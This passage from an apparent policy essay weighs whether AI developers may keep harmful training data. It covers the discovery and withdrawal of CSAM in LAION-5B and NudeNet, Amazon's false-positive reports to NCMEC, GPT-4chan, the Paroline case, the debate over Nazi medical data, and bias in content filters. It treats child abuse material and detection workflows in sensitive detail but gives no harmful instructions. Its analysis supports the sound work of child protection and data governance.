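| Limited retention | GIFCT members delete files after a set period | Works for the files, but not for anything the model has memorised |
| Access logs | Secure research centres record what each user does | Works for the dataset and a hosted model, but not for published weights |
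| Outside supervision | START helped to review GIFCT's database | Works if the supervisors can test the model as well as inspect the data |
| Support for workers | Software recognises repeat images so that staff see fewer of them | Works in the same way |

Detectors are easier to control than generative models, although they are not harmless. Coelho and colleagues warn that people can sometimes reconstruct training data from a finished model. Ernesto and colleagues conclude that nobody should publish a model trained directly on abuse images, and that offenders could use a public detector to search for more. But an organisation can keep a detector on its own servers and share only the labels it produces, so others can benefit from the detector without having a copy.

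Users of a generative model, by contrast, receive the text or pictures it produces. The company can screen this output only while it hosts the model, and it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

A trained model is also much harder to inspect before it leaves the secure system. In the Data Airlock, police staff can read a short program and look at a graph of its results, but they could not find a memorised photograph by reading billions of weights. Testers can prompt the model to see whether it reproduces its training data, but it may still contain memorised material that their prompts did not bring out.

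The uses differ most clearly in how well they fit the rule of keeping the smallest necessary copy. Mendu and colleagues' text filter needed only a modest sample of web pages, whereas Li and colleagues' approach would require storing an enormous amount of toxic text for a large training run. Maini and colleagues' rewriting method fits the rule better because the developer can delete each original once it has a satisfactory replacement.

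For hateful text, a developer can therefore apply nearly all of trust-and-safety teams' practices to its dataset, but must decide separately whether the trained model is safe to release. For dangerous technical knowledge, the practices remain useful after training if the developer keeps the capable version on its own servers and gives only approved users access, as Roland and colleagues' removable modules would allow. For abuse images, a secure facility like the Data Airlock can support training a detector where the law authorises it, but would not make a generator trained on the same images safe to release.

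## What happened when datasets were found to contain harmful material

When outsiders found harmful material in a public dataset, its maintainers usually withdrew the dataset within days. They could not recall copies people had already downloaded or models developers had already trained on it. In most of these cases nobody had meant to include the worst material, so the cases are much better evidence about careless collection than about deliberate inclusion.

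### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion pictures on the web, taken from Common Crawl. Each entry gives a link, a caption and a score for how likely the picture is to be unsuitable for work, but not the picture itself. Knowing Machines' *Models all the way* calculates that looking at each picture for one second, as a full-time job, would take 781 years.

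LAION knew that its datasets might contain illegal images. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe warned that an earlier, smaller LAION dataset contained pornography and images of rape. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, LAION's lead engineer told a researcher in a public chat that the team had tried to remove links to abuse images but could not guarantee that it had removed them all. Nobody had measured the problem, partly because the law bars ordinary researchers from searching for such images.

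David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied harm online, began to measure it in about September 2023. An outside party had told his team that it had found suspicious pictures and could not get anyone to act. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about the method, which worked roughly as follows:

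1. The team chose entries that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be unsafe, and sent the links to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's servers fetched each picture and compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. The team sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully look at such pictures. They confirmed the real matches and threw out the false ones.
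3. LAION had also represented each picture as a list of numbers, and pictures of similar subjects have similar lists. The team used the confirmed matches to find entries like them, and put those through PhotoDNA too.
4. To find abuse images that nobody had fingerprinted yet, the team ran Thorn's classifier in a temporary cloud system and passed the links with the highest scores to C3P.
5. Finally, the team compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

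The third step was the most productive. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 initial matches led to 2,773 similar entries. About 1,954 of those pictures were still online, and 88 of them matched known abuse images. A random search would have been impractical because Microsoft's service normally accepted about five links a second, and at that speed checking the whole dataset would have taken some 37 years.

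*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected items of CSAM, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, Thiel's team viewed no abuse images and passed the links to NCMEC and C3P so that hosts could take the pictures down.

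The real number was probably higher. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were already dead, and developers may have downloaded some of those pictures before the links died. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times what he had found. The total mattered mainly to people who had downloaded the pictures, since having only a list of links does not normally count as possession.

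### Withdrawal and reissue

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) called the removal a temporary precaution. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it also said that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of any abuse images.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer first. The complaint seems partly fair, because the links stayed available the whole time. But LAION had known about the risk for two years and had relied on its own filters. Thiel says that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have screened out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset. Its keyword filter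 looked for terms such as "underaged", which people who post these images do not use and image software does not recognise.

Each organization in the data supply chain could hold another responsible. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Common Crawl's director said it was up to LAION to scan the data it took. LAION said that its datasets were for research and advised against building products on them, but companies did so anyway.

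If LAION had simply deleted the few thousand links to abuse images, anyone with the old version of the dataset could have identified those links by comparing the two versions. Thiel told Hendrix that he had started the project expecting just to find the links and remove them, but that this problem changed his mind.

On 30 August 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a new version of its dataset with about 5.5 billion entries (LAION, 2024). It removed far more entries than it needed to, so that people who hold an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal. Even the less strict of the two new versions omits some 65 million entries, of which about one in 29,000 linked to a suspected abuse image. The stricter version omits about 176 million, including most of the pornography. Users of either version must say where they work and what they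 want the data for.

To find the illegal links, LAION obtained more than 16 million fingerprints from C3P and the IWF, and more from Thiel. It had already fingerprinted the pictures in its dataset in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping them, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that Stanford had reported as validated. It also removed links, reported by Human Rights Watch, to lawful pictures of children that might reveal private information.

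LAION goes too far in saying that its figure of 2,236 refutes claims of many thousands. It calls the figure an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but the figure covers only images that the child protection groups already knew about. LAION also compared exact fingerprints, which no longer match if someone has resized the picture. It got 1,714 matches from the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied, so at least 1,400 matched nothing. The wider deletion may have caught some of what the matching missed, since nearly all the matches were among the entries with the highest scores for unsafe content.

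### Copies and trained models

LAION asked everyone who had the dataset to delete or clean it, but it had no list of those people and no way to check whether they complied. On Hugging Face, the site where LAION and many others share datasets, the user mattmdjaga asked in a thread titled *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* whether a LAION subset still available had been checked for abuse images. Someone at LAION replied that a general filter had removed as much as possible and that, as far as they knew, LAION did not have all of NCMEC's fingerprints.

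The models were harder to deal with than the data. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was trained partly on LAION-5B, and Thiel estimated that people had probably built thousands of other models on it. Many of these specialised in explicit images. His report recommended that hosting sites stop distributing versions without safeguards. Days after it was published, he told Hendrix that he knew of no site that had done so, although most of the harm was in the models.

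Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, about eight months after the report, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted. Other users soon uploaded a copy to the same site. Removing that copy too would not have achieved much, because the model was already on many people's own computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of C3P told O'Brien and Hadero. Stability AI, which had helped develop the model, replied that it hosted only filtered versions.

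Google is the main exception, because it checked the data before releasing a model. It trained its first Imagen image generator partly on a LAION dataset, and in 2022 it decided not to make the model public after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data.

It is unclear how much the abuse images changed what Stable Diffusion could produce. Thiel's report says that they probably had some influence, beyond the model's ability to combine sexual activity with children. The relevant passage, quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, does not claim a drastic effect. The validated images made up only about one in 5.8 million images in the dataset, and Friedrich and colleagues' experiment suggests that a generator can produce unsafe pictures without training on any. Thiel was more specifically concerned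 that some images appeared many times. Image models are more likely to memorise repeated pictures, so they may have learned the likenesses of particular victims. There is reason to delete the images whatever their effect on the models, because each copy harms the child.

Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested fingerprinting the worst models, the way platforms fingerprint abuse images, so hosting sites could recognise and block them. Nobody was doing this at the time. Fingerprinting would catch exact copies, but further training changes a model's weights and therefore its fingerprint.

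### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, Amazon checked public web data that it had gathered for AI models against known abuse images. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had detected 1,098,047 possible cases, removed them all before training and reported them to NCMEC. In all of 2024, NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI from all sources, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

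NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the reports contained almost no information about where the files came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. Her comments appear in a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Without a source, NCMEC could not ask a website to remove a picture, and police had nowhere to start looking for the child. NCMEC later said the reports had not included the files or their digital fingerprints.

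Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from outside sources and did not have the details. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* reports that an Amazon representative had told NCMEC that Amazon's systems were designed not to keep information about the content. A company has good reasons not to keep suspected abuse images longer than the law requires, but those reasons do not apply to web addresses, which a crawler needs to fetch anything. Amazon did later find addresses for some of the confirmed images and gave them to NCMEC. In 2025, by NCMEC's count, other companies made more than 12,000 reports of abuse images from training data. McNulty said these reports contained enough detail to pass on to police.

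Nearly all of Amazon's reports turned out to be wrong. In January 2026 the company said it had set its scanner to flag even weak matches, which produced many false positives. NCMEC said it had learned this only the week before. Amazon's staff reviewed the files, confirmed 4,376 as abuse images, and concluded that the other 99.6 percent were not. The company retracted the reports of those files. Amazon had scanned billions of files, so the confirmed images made up at most about two in every million.

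A loose match setting makes sense for cleaning data, because losing a million harmless files out of billions does a developer almost no harm, while missing an abuse image is serious. It makes much less sense for automatic reporting, because every false report takes time from people trying to find children. The obvious solution is to delete files on a weak match but report them only after someone has checked them. Amazon now does this and includes the source address in its reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. This requires employees to look at the flagged pictures, some of which are real abuse images.

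The public misunderstood NCMEC's figures on AI-related reports from the start. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 such reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces much of the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. A company could tick it because its model had produced an abuse image or because it had found an old abuse photograph in its training data. Techdirt points out that the newspaper's correction a day later said only that the total included attempts to make such images. The press release for a Senate bill on keeping abuse images out of AI models repeated the mistake.

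Pfefferkorn first took the Bloomberg story to mean that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of photographs of real victims, then added an update about the false positives. Within a year, the same reports had appeared to show a surge in synthetic images, then a very large number of real ones, and finally about 4,400 real ones along with false positives from a badly adjusted scanner.

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing AI-generated abuse images, making them or trying to, so it would be wrong to conclude that such images are rare. The Amazon figures don't show whether they are rare or common, and are not a sound basis for estimating how much abuse material a typical training set contains.

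### Three smaller cases

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman built the *80 Million Tiny Images* dataset in the 2000s by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and labelling each picture with its search term. The nouns included racist and misogynistic slurs, which became labels on pictures of people. Prabhu and Birhane pointed this out in June 2020, and the three researchers withdrew the dataset within days. They decided not to repair it because there were too many pictures to check by hand, and each was only 32 pixels wide, too small for a person to recognise reliably. They asked anyone with a copy to delete it.

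NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity. It had been on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since 2019. In October 2025, C3P announced that NudeNet contained more than 120 pictures of known or identified victims of child sexual abuse. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used a ready-made detector trained on them. Academic Torrents removed the dataset after C3P sent it a notice.

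Mark Russo, an app developer, alerted the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) to abuse images in the NudeNet dataset. He had put the dataset in his Google Drive to test a nudity detector, and Google suspended his account after its scanner found the images. Google later restored the account and accepted that he had meant no harm. Many researchers presumably held the same files for years without knowing what they contained, on computers that nobody scanned.

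GPT-4chan is the only one of these cases in which someone set out to train on hateful text. Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Hugging Face blocked the model within about a week of its announcement, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies stayed available elsewhere. Kilcher pointed out that it did better than the original GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but he had not built it to make anything safer, and he released it without any correction.

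### Why withdrawn data stays in use

The best evidence on what happens after a dataset is withdrawn comes from research on datasets of faces and people. In 2021 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan reviewed about 1,000 papers that cited three such datasets. The creators had withdrawn two of them in 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, which contained millions of pictures of celebrities and other people, and DukeMTMC, which came from cameras on a university campus. Researchers went on using both long afterwards. Some had kept the original files or got them from file-sharing sites. Others used new datasets made from the old ones, or models already trained on them. The withdrawal notices did not help much, because the creators often failed to explain clearly what was wrong or whether people should stop using the data.

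Nobody appears to have made a similar count for LAION-5B, but the later cases, such as the mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fit the pattern. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, is still one of the most common tests in machine learning. Continued use is not always harmful, however. CIFAR-10's ten labels are words such as "airplane" and "frog", so it does not include the slurs that discredited the larger collection.

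| Case | Who found the material | Was its presence known? | How fast was the withdrawal? | Copies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Outside researchers | LAION knew that it was possible | Within a day of hearing of the report, 21 months after release | LAION asked holders to delete or clean them | Remained in use; Runway removed one after eight months |
| Amazon's web data | Amazon | Not before the scan | Before training | Not public | Amazon says that none trained on the flagged files |
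| 80 Million Tiny Images | Outside researchers | The creators said they had not known | Within days, after about 12 years | Creators asked holders to delete them; CIFAR-10 remains | No recall |
| NudeNet | An app developer, then C3P | Users apparently did not know | Soon after C3P's notice, after six years | Unknown number remain | Detectors remained in use |
| GPT-4chan | No search needed | Yes, it was the purpose | Within about a week | Remained on other sites | The host blocked the model itself |

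The three withdrawn datasets stayed public mostly because the harmful material took so long to find. The host or maintainer acted quickly once someone had evidence, but by then LAION-5B had been public for almost two years, NudeNet for six and 80 Million Tiny Images for about twelve. Scanning data before release is more effective than promising to withdraw it afterwards. Only Amazon, which checked first, avoided the problem of copies and trained models altogether, though it handled the results badly.

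### Accident and intention

None of these cases tests the claim that harmful data can make a model safer. Nobody compared a corrected Stable Diffusion with one trained on cleaner pictures, or tried to steer GPT-4chan away from abuse. Li and colleagues later trained models on posts from the same 4chan board and measured how well they could correct them, which is the kind of evidence a developer would need. A critic who cites LAION-5B against such an experiment is mostly objecting that LAION published links it had not properly checked.

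LAION knew that LAION-5B contained sexually explicit, racist and abusive pictures, and deliberately left them in so that safety researchers could use them. It did not choose to include child abuse images, but nearly all the ones it later found through matching were among the pictures its software had scored as most likely to be unsafe, which a stricter filter would have removed.

A collection of hateful text is unlikely to contain anything that is illegal to possess in most countries. But a developer who keeps lawful pornography from the web for safety research is keeping the part of the data where illegal images are most likely to be, and needs to check it against the child protection groups' lists before anyone downloads a copy.

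## Can a safety benefit justify using the material?

A developer who keeps harmful material for safety reasons relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Training on the material makes the model safer.
2. Nothing less harmful would work as well.
3. The use adds little harm, because the material already exists.
4. Nobody whom the use harms has a right that forbids it.

If any premise is false, the safety argument fails, although the developer may have another reason to keep the material. The argument sometimes succeeds for hateful text. It usually fails for dangerous knowledge, because training on it makes the model more dangerous. For photographs of child sexual abuse, the argument fails for image generators and would probably still fail if researchers found a benefit, but it is harder to judge for detectors.

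### The benefit and its substitutes

The evidence that training on raw hateful text helps comes from small models, and the benefit appears only after the developer has corrected them. Rewriting the text has also worked, so a developer can rarely show that it needs the original wording. A developer who instead adds commentary to the original text can fairly say that it needs the hateful material, but it should also count the harm to the people who have to check the labels.

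Most experiments on dangerous knowledge contradict the first premise. The main exception is Glarou and Jaggi's method, which uses dangerous documents to make their contents harder to relearn. Vaccine researchers would benefit from a model that knows virology, but a separate, restricted model could help them without giving everyone the same knowledge.

No experiment shows that training a generator on abuse images makes it safer, and the closest evidence suggests the opposite. Abuse images do help train detectors, and detectors built without them have so far been less accurate. A developer who cites the importance of protecting children still needs evidence that this particular use would protect them.

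### Does it matter that the material already exists?

A private copy of a public forum changes very little for the people insulted there. But a model trained on the copy can write new insults about other people, so the added harm depends on how well the developer corrects the model and who can use it. People named in the posts have a further reason to object, because the model might repeat a rumour about them after it has been deleted from the forum.

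Training a model on dangerous knowledge can add harm even when the material is already public. Anyone can download a specialist paper on virology, but a capable model could help a novice use it. The added harm is the difference between what that person could do with the model and what they could do with a search engine. This difference grows as models improve, even if the documents stay the same.

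Anyone who holds a widely shared abuse image can also say that it was already in circulation. The US Supreme Court dealt with a version of this claim in *Paroline v. United States*, a compensation case in which Kennedy (2014) wrote the majority opinion. The case concerned a woman the courts called Amy, whose uncle abused her when she was eight and nine to produce images. Therapy seemed to have helped her, but at 17 she learned that people were trading the images online, and her trauma returned. Between 2002 and 2013, police sent NCMEC more than 70,000 images of her abuse, according to an NCMEC statement reproduced in *Supreme Court Decision (April 23, 2014)*.

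Doyle Paroline had two of those images. Amy did not know who he was, and both sides agreed that none of her losses came from knowing about him. The New York Times reported that she asked him for her full losses, about $3.4 million, and that he said he owed her nothing.

Kennedy accepted that thousands of people would have viewed the images even if Paroline had not, so nobody could prove that his copies had made the victim's losses worse. He still held that Paroline had to pay an amount reflecting his part in the harm. He discussed an example from a standard work on injury law, in which three people lean on a car at the same time and it rolls off a cliff. Any two of them could have moved it, but each is still a cause of the crash.

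The same reasoning rebuts a developer's claim that one more copy makes no difference, so for abuse images the third premise is wrong if it means that a further use adds no harm. The harm from a single use may still be small. Kennedy called Paroline's part "very minor" and refused to make him pay for what thousands of others had done.

Kennedy wrote cautiously in *Paroline* that every viewing repeats the abuse "in a sense", and that nobody could identify a separate loss that Paroline had caused. Later accounts sometimes simplify the decision. Justia's *United States v. Monzel* (2019), a summary of a later appeal, says *Paroline* held that every viewing inflicts distinct harm on the child.

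### When only a machine reads the image

A developer could train a model on pictures without anyone ever looking at them. Amy's losses in *Paroline* came from knowing that people were looking at pictures of her. If a developer obtained the images from the police, trained in a sealed facility and then deleted its copies, the audience would not grow and no seller would profit. On this view, the training does not wrong her in the way a viewer does.

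This is a reasonable point about viewing, but it leaves out much of what Amy objected to. "I want it all erased. I want it all stopped," she wrote in her statement to the trial court. She said she was as powerless to stop the pictures as she had been to stop her uncle. A developer who trains on the pictures without asking her takes away more of her control over them, even if nobody views them.

The developer also can't rely on her never finding out. If she learned that a company had built a product from pictures of her abuse, she would have a new reason to be afraid, particularly if the product generated images, because people might see her face in them.

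However, an objection to all machine reading of abuse images would be too broad, because it would also rule out hash matching. Few people think hash matching wrongs the child, because it helps to get copies removed, which is what Amy asked for. A detector can serve the same purpose. A generator trained on her pictures would not help remove them, and the developer would be using a record of her abuse to make something for other people.

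Processing an image by machine is therefore a use of it, and whether that use wrongs the person shown depends largely on its purpose. One survivor's statement isn't enough to show what others would accept. Some might want their images used to stop a generator from producing more such material, while others might object even to their use in a detector. A developer who has asked none of them can't assume they would agree.

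### The debate over Nazi medical data

The closest well-developed comparison is the debate about using medical data from Nazi concentration camps. *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (Caplan, 2021) describes how scientists at Dachau held 300 to 400 prisoners in tanks of icy water or left them naked in freezing weather, and killed about 80 of them. The German air force wanted to know how long pilots shot down over the North Sea could survive and how to revive them.

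The Dachau hypothermia results interested later researchers because no ethical experiment could cool people as much. Robert Pozos, an American hypothermia expert, never let a volunteer's temperature fall below 35°C. The Dachau experimenters let their victims cool to 26.5°C before trying to revive them, according to NOVA's *Holocaust on Trial*. They found that rapid rewarming in hot water worked best.

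Supporters of using the data point out that nobody can undo the crime. John Hayward, a Canadian researcher, used the Dachau measurements to estimate how long survival suits would protect people in dangerously cold water. He said he did not want to use them, but "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world". *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* goes further and argues that using the results of unethical past research is a duty if the benefit is valuable enough.

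Cohen, in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, supports this view with an imagined case. A doctor murders one patient by removing his heart, and a second patient will die without a transplant. Cohen argues that surgeons should transplant the heart, because throwing it away would let the second patient die and would not help the murdered man. But he acknowledges that the heart is almost certain to help, whereas the benefit of the Nazi data is much less certain.

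Cohen also describes a real dispute from 1989, when scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency considered using Nazi data on phosgene, a poisonous gas that factories still used. The data came from experiments on 52 French prisoners, four of whom died. After 22 of the agency's scientists protested, its head, Lee Thomas, refused to use the data, saying that animal experiments and records of workplace accidents could provide similar information. Cohen calls that decision "stupid" because people living near the factories were at risk. Yet he also says it was unclear whether the Nazi data would have changed the estimate of the danger, and if it would not have, refusing to use it did not harm them.

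Opponents argue that using such material sends a message about the victims. Fink, in *Reject Nazi Data*, says that a society that willingly uses such data tacitly endorses how the experimenters got it. Pozos once wanted to publish the Dachau results with his own commentary but later changed his mind. In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, he concludes that using them reinforces the Nazi idea that some people's lives are worth less than others', even though he thinks some of the data were scientifically useful.

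Refusing to use the data may mean giving up something valuable, and for some people that sacrifice is part of the reason to refuse. Martin (1986), in *Using Nazi Scientific Data*, compares discarding possibly valuable data with burying the dead in expensive coffins. People often find a ceremony of respect more meaningful when they give something up for it. This explains why someone might sensibly refuse a useful dataset, but the refusal is harder to defend when a patient who had no part in the decision suffers for it.

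The quality of the data is also disputed. Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, found critical shortcomings in the Dachau study's scientific content and credibility. Cohen reports one problem that Leo Alexander, an American army doctor, noticed after the war. The official report said that prisoners died after 53 to 100 minutes, but the experimenter's own notes gave times from 80 minutes to five or six hours. Pozos replies that trained scientists helped run the experiments, and that later ethical studies confirmed some findings, including that another person's body heat is a poor way to warm someone. But if ethical research can confirm a finding, it can also replace the original data, at least for milder cold.

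A very strict refusal to use data can even prevent people from examining whether the data are worth having. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called it offensive that the journal had published the Dachau data, even though they appeared in an article by Berger that criticised them. The legal ban on training with abuse images similarly limits research.

Several writers take a middle position and would allow use under conditions. Caplan accepts it when there is no other way to save lives or to prevent disability or intense suffering. He worries that tainted information otherwise becomes part of ordinary science unnoticed, so he wants teachers and authors to say where it came from. Kristine Moe, a journalist quoted by NOVA, expects scientists to use the data only if it is clearly valid and there is no alternative. Cohen thinks that the worse the crime,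 the stronger the case for use has to be.

Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, propose a procedure for applying such conditions. An international institute would keep a register of valuable data from unethical research. Researchers could use the data only with approval from a board that included doctors, ethicists and representatives of the victims. The expected health benefit would have to exceed a set minimum, which would rule out uses such as cosmetics, and researchers would have to label the data as unethical in every publication.

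The role of victims' representatives is based partly on the work of the philosopher Carol Quinn, which Farahani and Janhonen discuss. She connects dignity with control over one's own life. The experimenters took that control away, and giving victims or their families control over the data could restore some of it. They would not necessarily refuse its use, since Pozos reports that a small number of Dachau survivors thought using the data was permissible.

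### Where the comparison breaks down

A generator trained on abuse images would fail even the tests proposed by people who accept some use of Nazi data, because nobody has shown a clear benefit, developers have lawful methods to try, and the people in the images have no say. A detector does better on Caplan's test, because it can help police find a child who is still being abused, and detection methods that avoid abuse images are less accurate.

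The comparison with the Dachau data is too generous to a developer. An abuse photograph shows the crime and often the victim's face, which a table of body temperatures does not. A closer parallel is a well-known anatomical atlas that Caplan mentions, with pictures based on dissections of victims of Nazi atrocities. Surgeons who consult it look at the victims' bodies. The Dachau experiments ended in the 1940s, but people still produce and trade abuse images, so a developer who paid for them could encourage new abuse.

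Training also makes it hard to satisfy the conditions proposed by Caplan and by Farahani and Janhonen. An author can note that a figure came from Dachau. A developer can document its training data, but it can't attach a warning to whatever a model learned from one photograph, and users won't know which outputs that photograph influenced. If a victim's family later withdraws permission, a journal can stop citing the data, but a developer may have to retrain the model.

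The charge of complicity is slightly weaker against a developer than against a researcher who uses the Dachau results. The Dachau scientists wanted other people to use their results, so a researcher who does so helps to complete their project. People who photograph child abuse do not do it to train safer models, so a developer who used the pictures for that would not be fulfilling their purpose. This does not answer Amy's objection, because she never agreed to the photographers' purpose or the developer's.

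The comparison fits the other two kinds of material less well. Most hateful posts and virology papers did not come from experiments on unwilling people, so using them does not continue an earlier wrong of that kind. The main worry about dangerous knowledge is what someone might do with it. But some of it raises both problems. Pozos notes that Japanese scientists used human subjects during the Second World War to develop ways of spreading plague and anthrax. A developer that found such results in its data would have to consider the victims as well as the risk of misuse.

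### The harm that filters do

Deleting anything suspicious can also wrong people, because filters remove text that people need, and the loss often falls on the groups the developer meant to protect. People whose pages are deleted usually never find out, so they can't object.

The best-known early evidence comes from a 2021 study of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. C4's makers had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 percent in White-aligned English. Such lists also remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. This filter is old and crude, but newer systems have related problems.

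*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers once a system is in use. Two of the filters were word lists, including the one used for C4, and two were trained classifiers. The paper tested all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the C4 word list and the three guardrails flagged.

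| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The gaps were similar even though organisations on different continents built the guardrails. Sentences about Central Americans were flagged most often, at 99.3 percent by the C4 list and 95.9 percent by Llama Guard. The other filters did not all follow the pattern. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people.

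Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates do not show how often a filter deletes an ordinary sentence about a woman or a transgender person. If one group's sentences were flagged mainly for sexual words, the C4 list would necessarily have a high rate for that group. The very high figures for Central Americans could also come from a narrow type of page, such as escort advertisements. The audit is good evidence that the filters treat groups differently within this sample, but weaker evidence about the web as a whole.

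Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students probably disagreed with the systems more often than they would have in a random sample. Two people also can't represent everyone these decisions affect.

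The students wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical information, 54 because they expressed a political view, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. One filter flagged a description of how a doctor examines a wart. A model trained without such pages may be worse at answering someone who is too embarrassed to ask a doctor. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one guardrail classified as toxic or as representing people in harmful ways. A developer can therefore lose useful text without removing much of the harmful text.

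Testimony is the strongest argument against removal. A survivor who describes her abuse may have to use many of the same words as an abuser. A crude filter for text about child sexual abuse could delete the *Paroline* opinion and Amy's statement with it. Caplan observes that as Holocaust survivors died, people seemed to cite their opinions less often, which made written and recorded testimony more important. If a developer deletes what victims wrote, its model will learn about abuse mostly from other people, including some who excuse it.

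This argument supports keeping testimony, dialect and health information, but it does not directly support keeping hateful text. No current filter separates them perfectly, so a developer who wants to keep the first group will also keep some hateful text. The developer can defend that choice without claiming that the hateful text makes the model safer.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge can also remove useful biology and medicine, though developers can reduce this loss by filtering more precisely. The concern about losing useful material barely applies to abuse images. A hash list identifies particular pictures rather than a subject, so removing the matches does not delete anyone's account of what happened to them.

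### Rights that block a use and costs to weigh

A large enough benefit can outweigh a harm, but it does not normally override a right. For example, a surgeon may not take a healthy person's organs without consent, even to save two other patients. Some people think such a right holds whatever the consequences, while others think it gives way in extreme cases. Farahani and Janhonen imagine that the Nazi data contained a cancer treatment far better than any available today, and suggest that many people's intuitions would change. Even with an exception for such cases, the right would forbid almost any use of the material that a developer is likely to propose.

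Photographs of real child sexual abuse support a limit of this kind. The child in the picture could not consent, and a developer who trains a generator on it treats the record of a crime against her as raw material. A benefit to other people, however large, is not her permission. On Quinn's view, an adult survivor could give permission for her own pictures, but she could not consent for the other people in a collection, and her consent would not make possession legal. Hash matching and detection are easier to reconcile with the right because they can serve the victims' interest in having the images found and removed.

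Nobody has the same claim over a wholly synthetic image, unless it uses a real child's likeness or comes from a model trained on real abuse. The other objections to such images, for example that they may normalise abuse, concern serious harms that someone could in principle weigh against a benefit, but British law does not let developers make that judgment themselves.

With hateful text, the developer can usually weigh the likely abuse against any safety benefit and against what a stricter filter would delete. People have good reason to object to a model that insults them, but they don't have a general right to keep insults out of its training data. A private person whom the posts name or describe has a stronger claim. It is closer to Amy's because it also concerns control over something taken without consent. The developer can usually respect that claim by removing the identifying details,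 with little loss.

Nobody has a right to have a scientific fact erased, and the possible victims of dangerous knowledge are usually unknown in advance. But they have a claim against anyone who exposes them to a serious risk of death for someone else's benefit. This claim can't forbid every risk, since even driving a car puts strangers in some danger. It is better to weigh the risk against the benefit, while recognizing that the harm could include thousands of deaths. An adapted version of Cohen's rule about the burden of proof would require stronger evidence from the developer as the possible harm grows. The developer would need the strongest evidence before publishing a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

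## What a developer's policy would need to say

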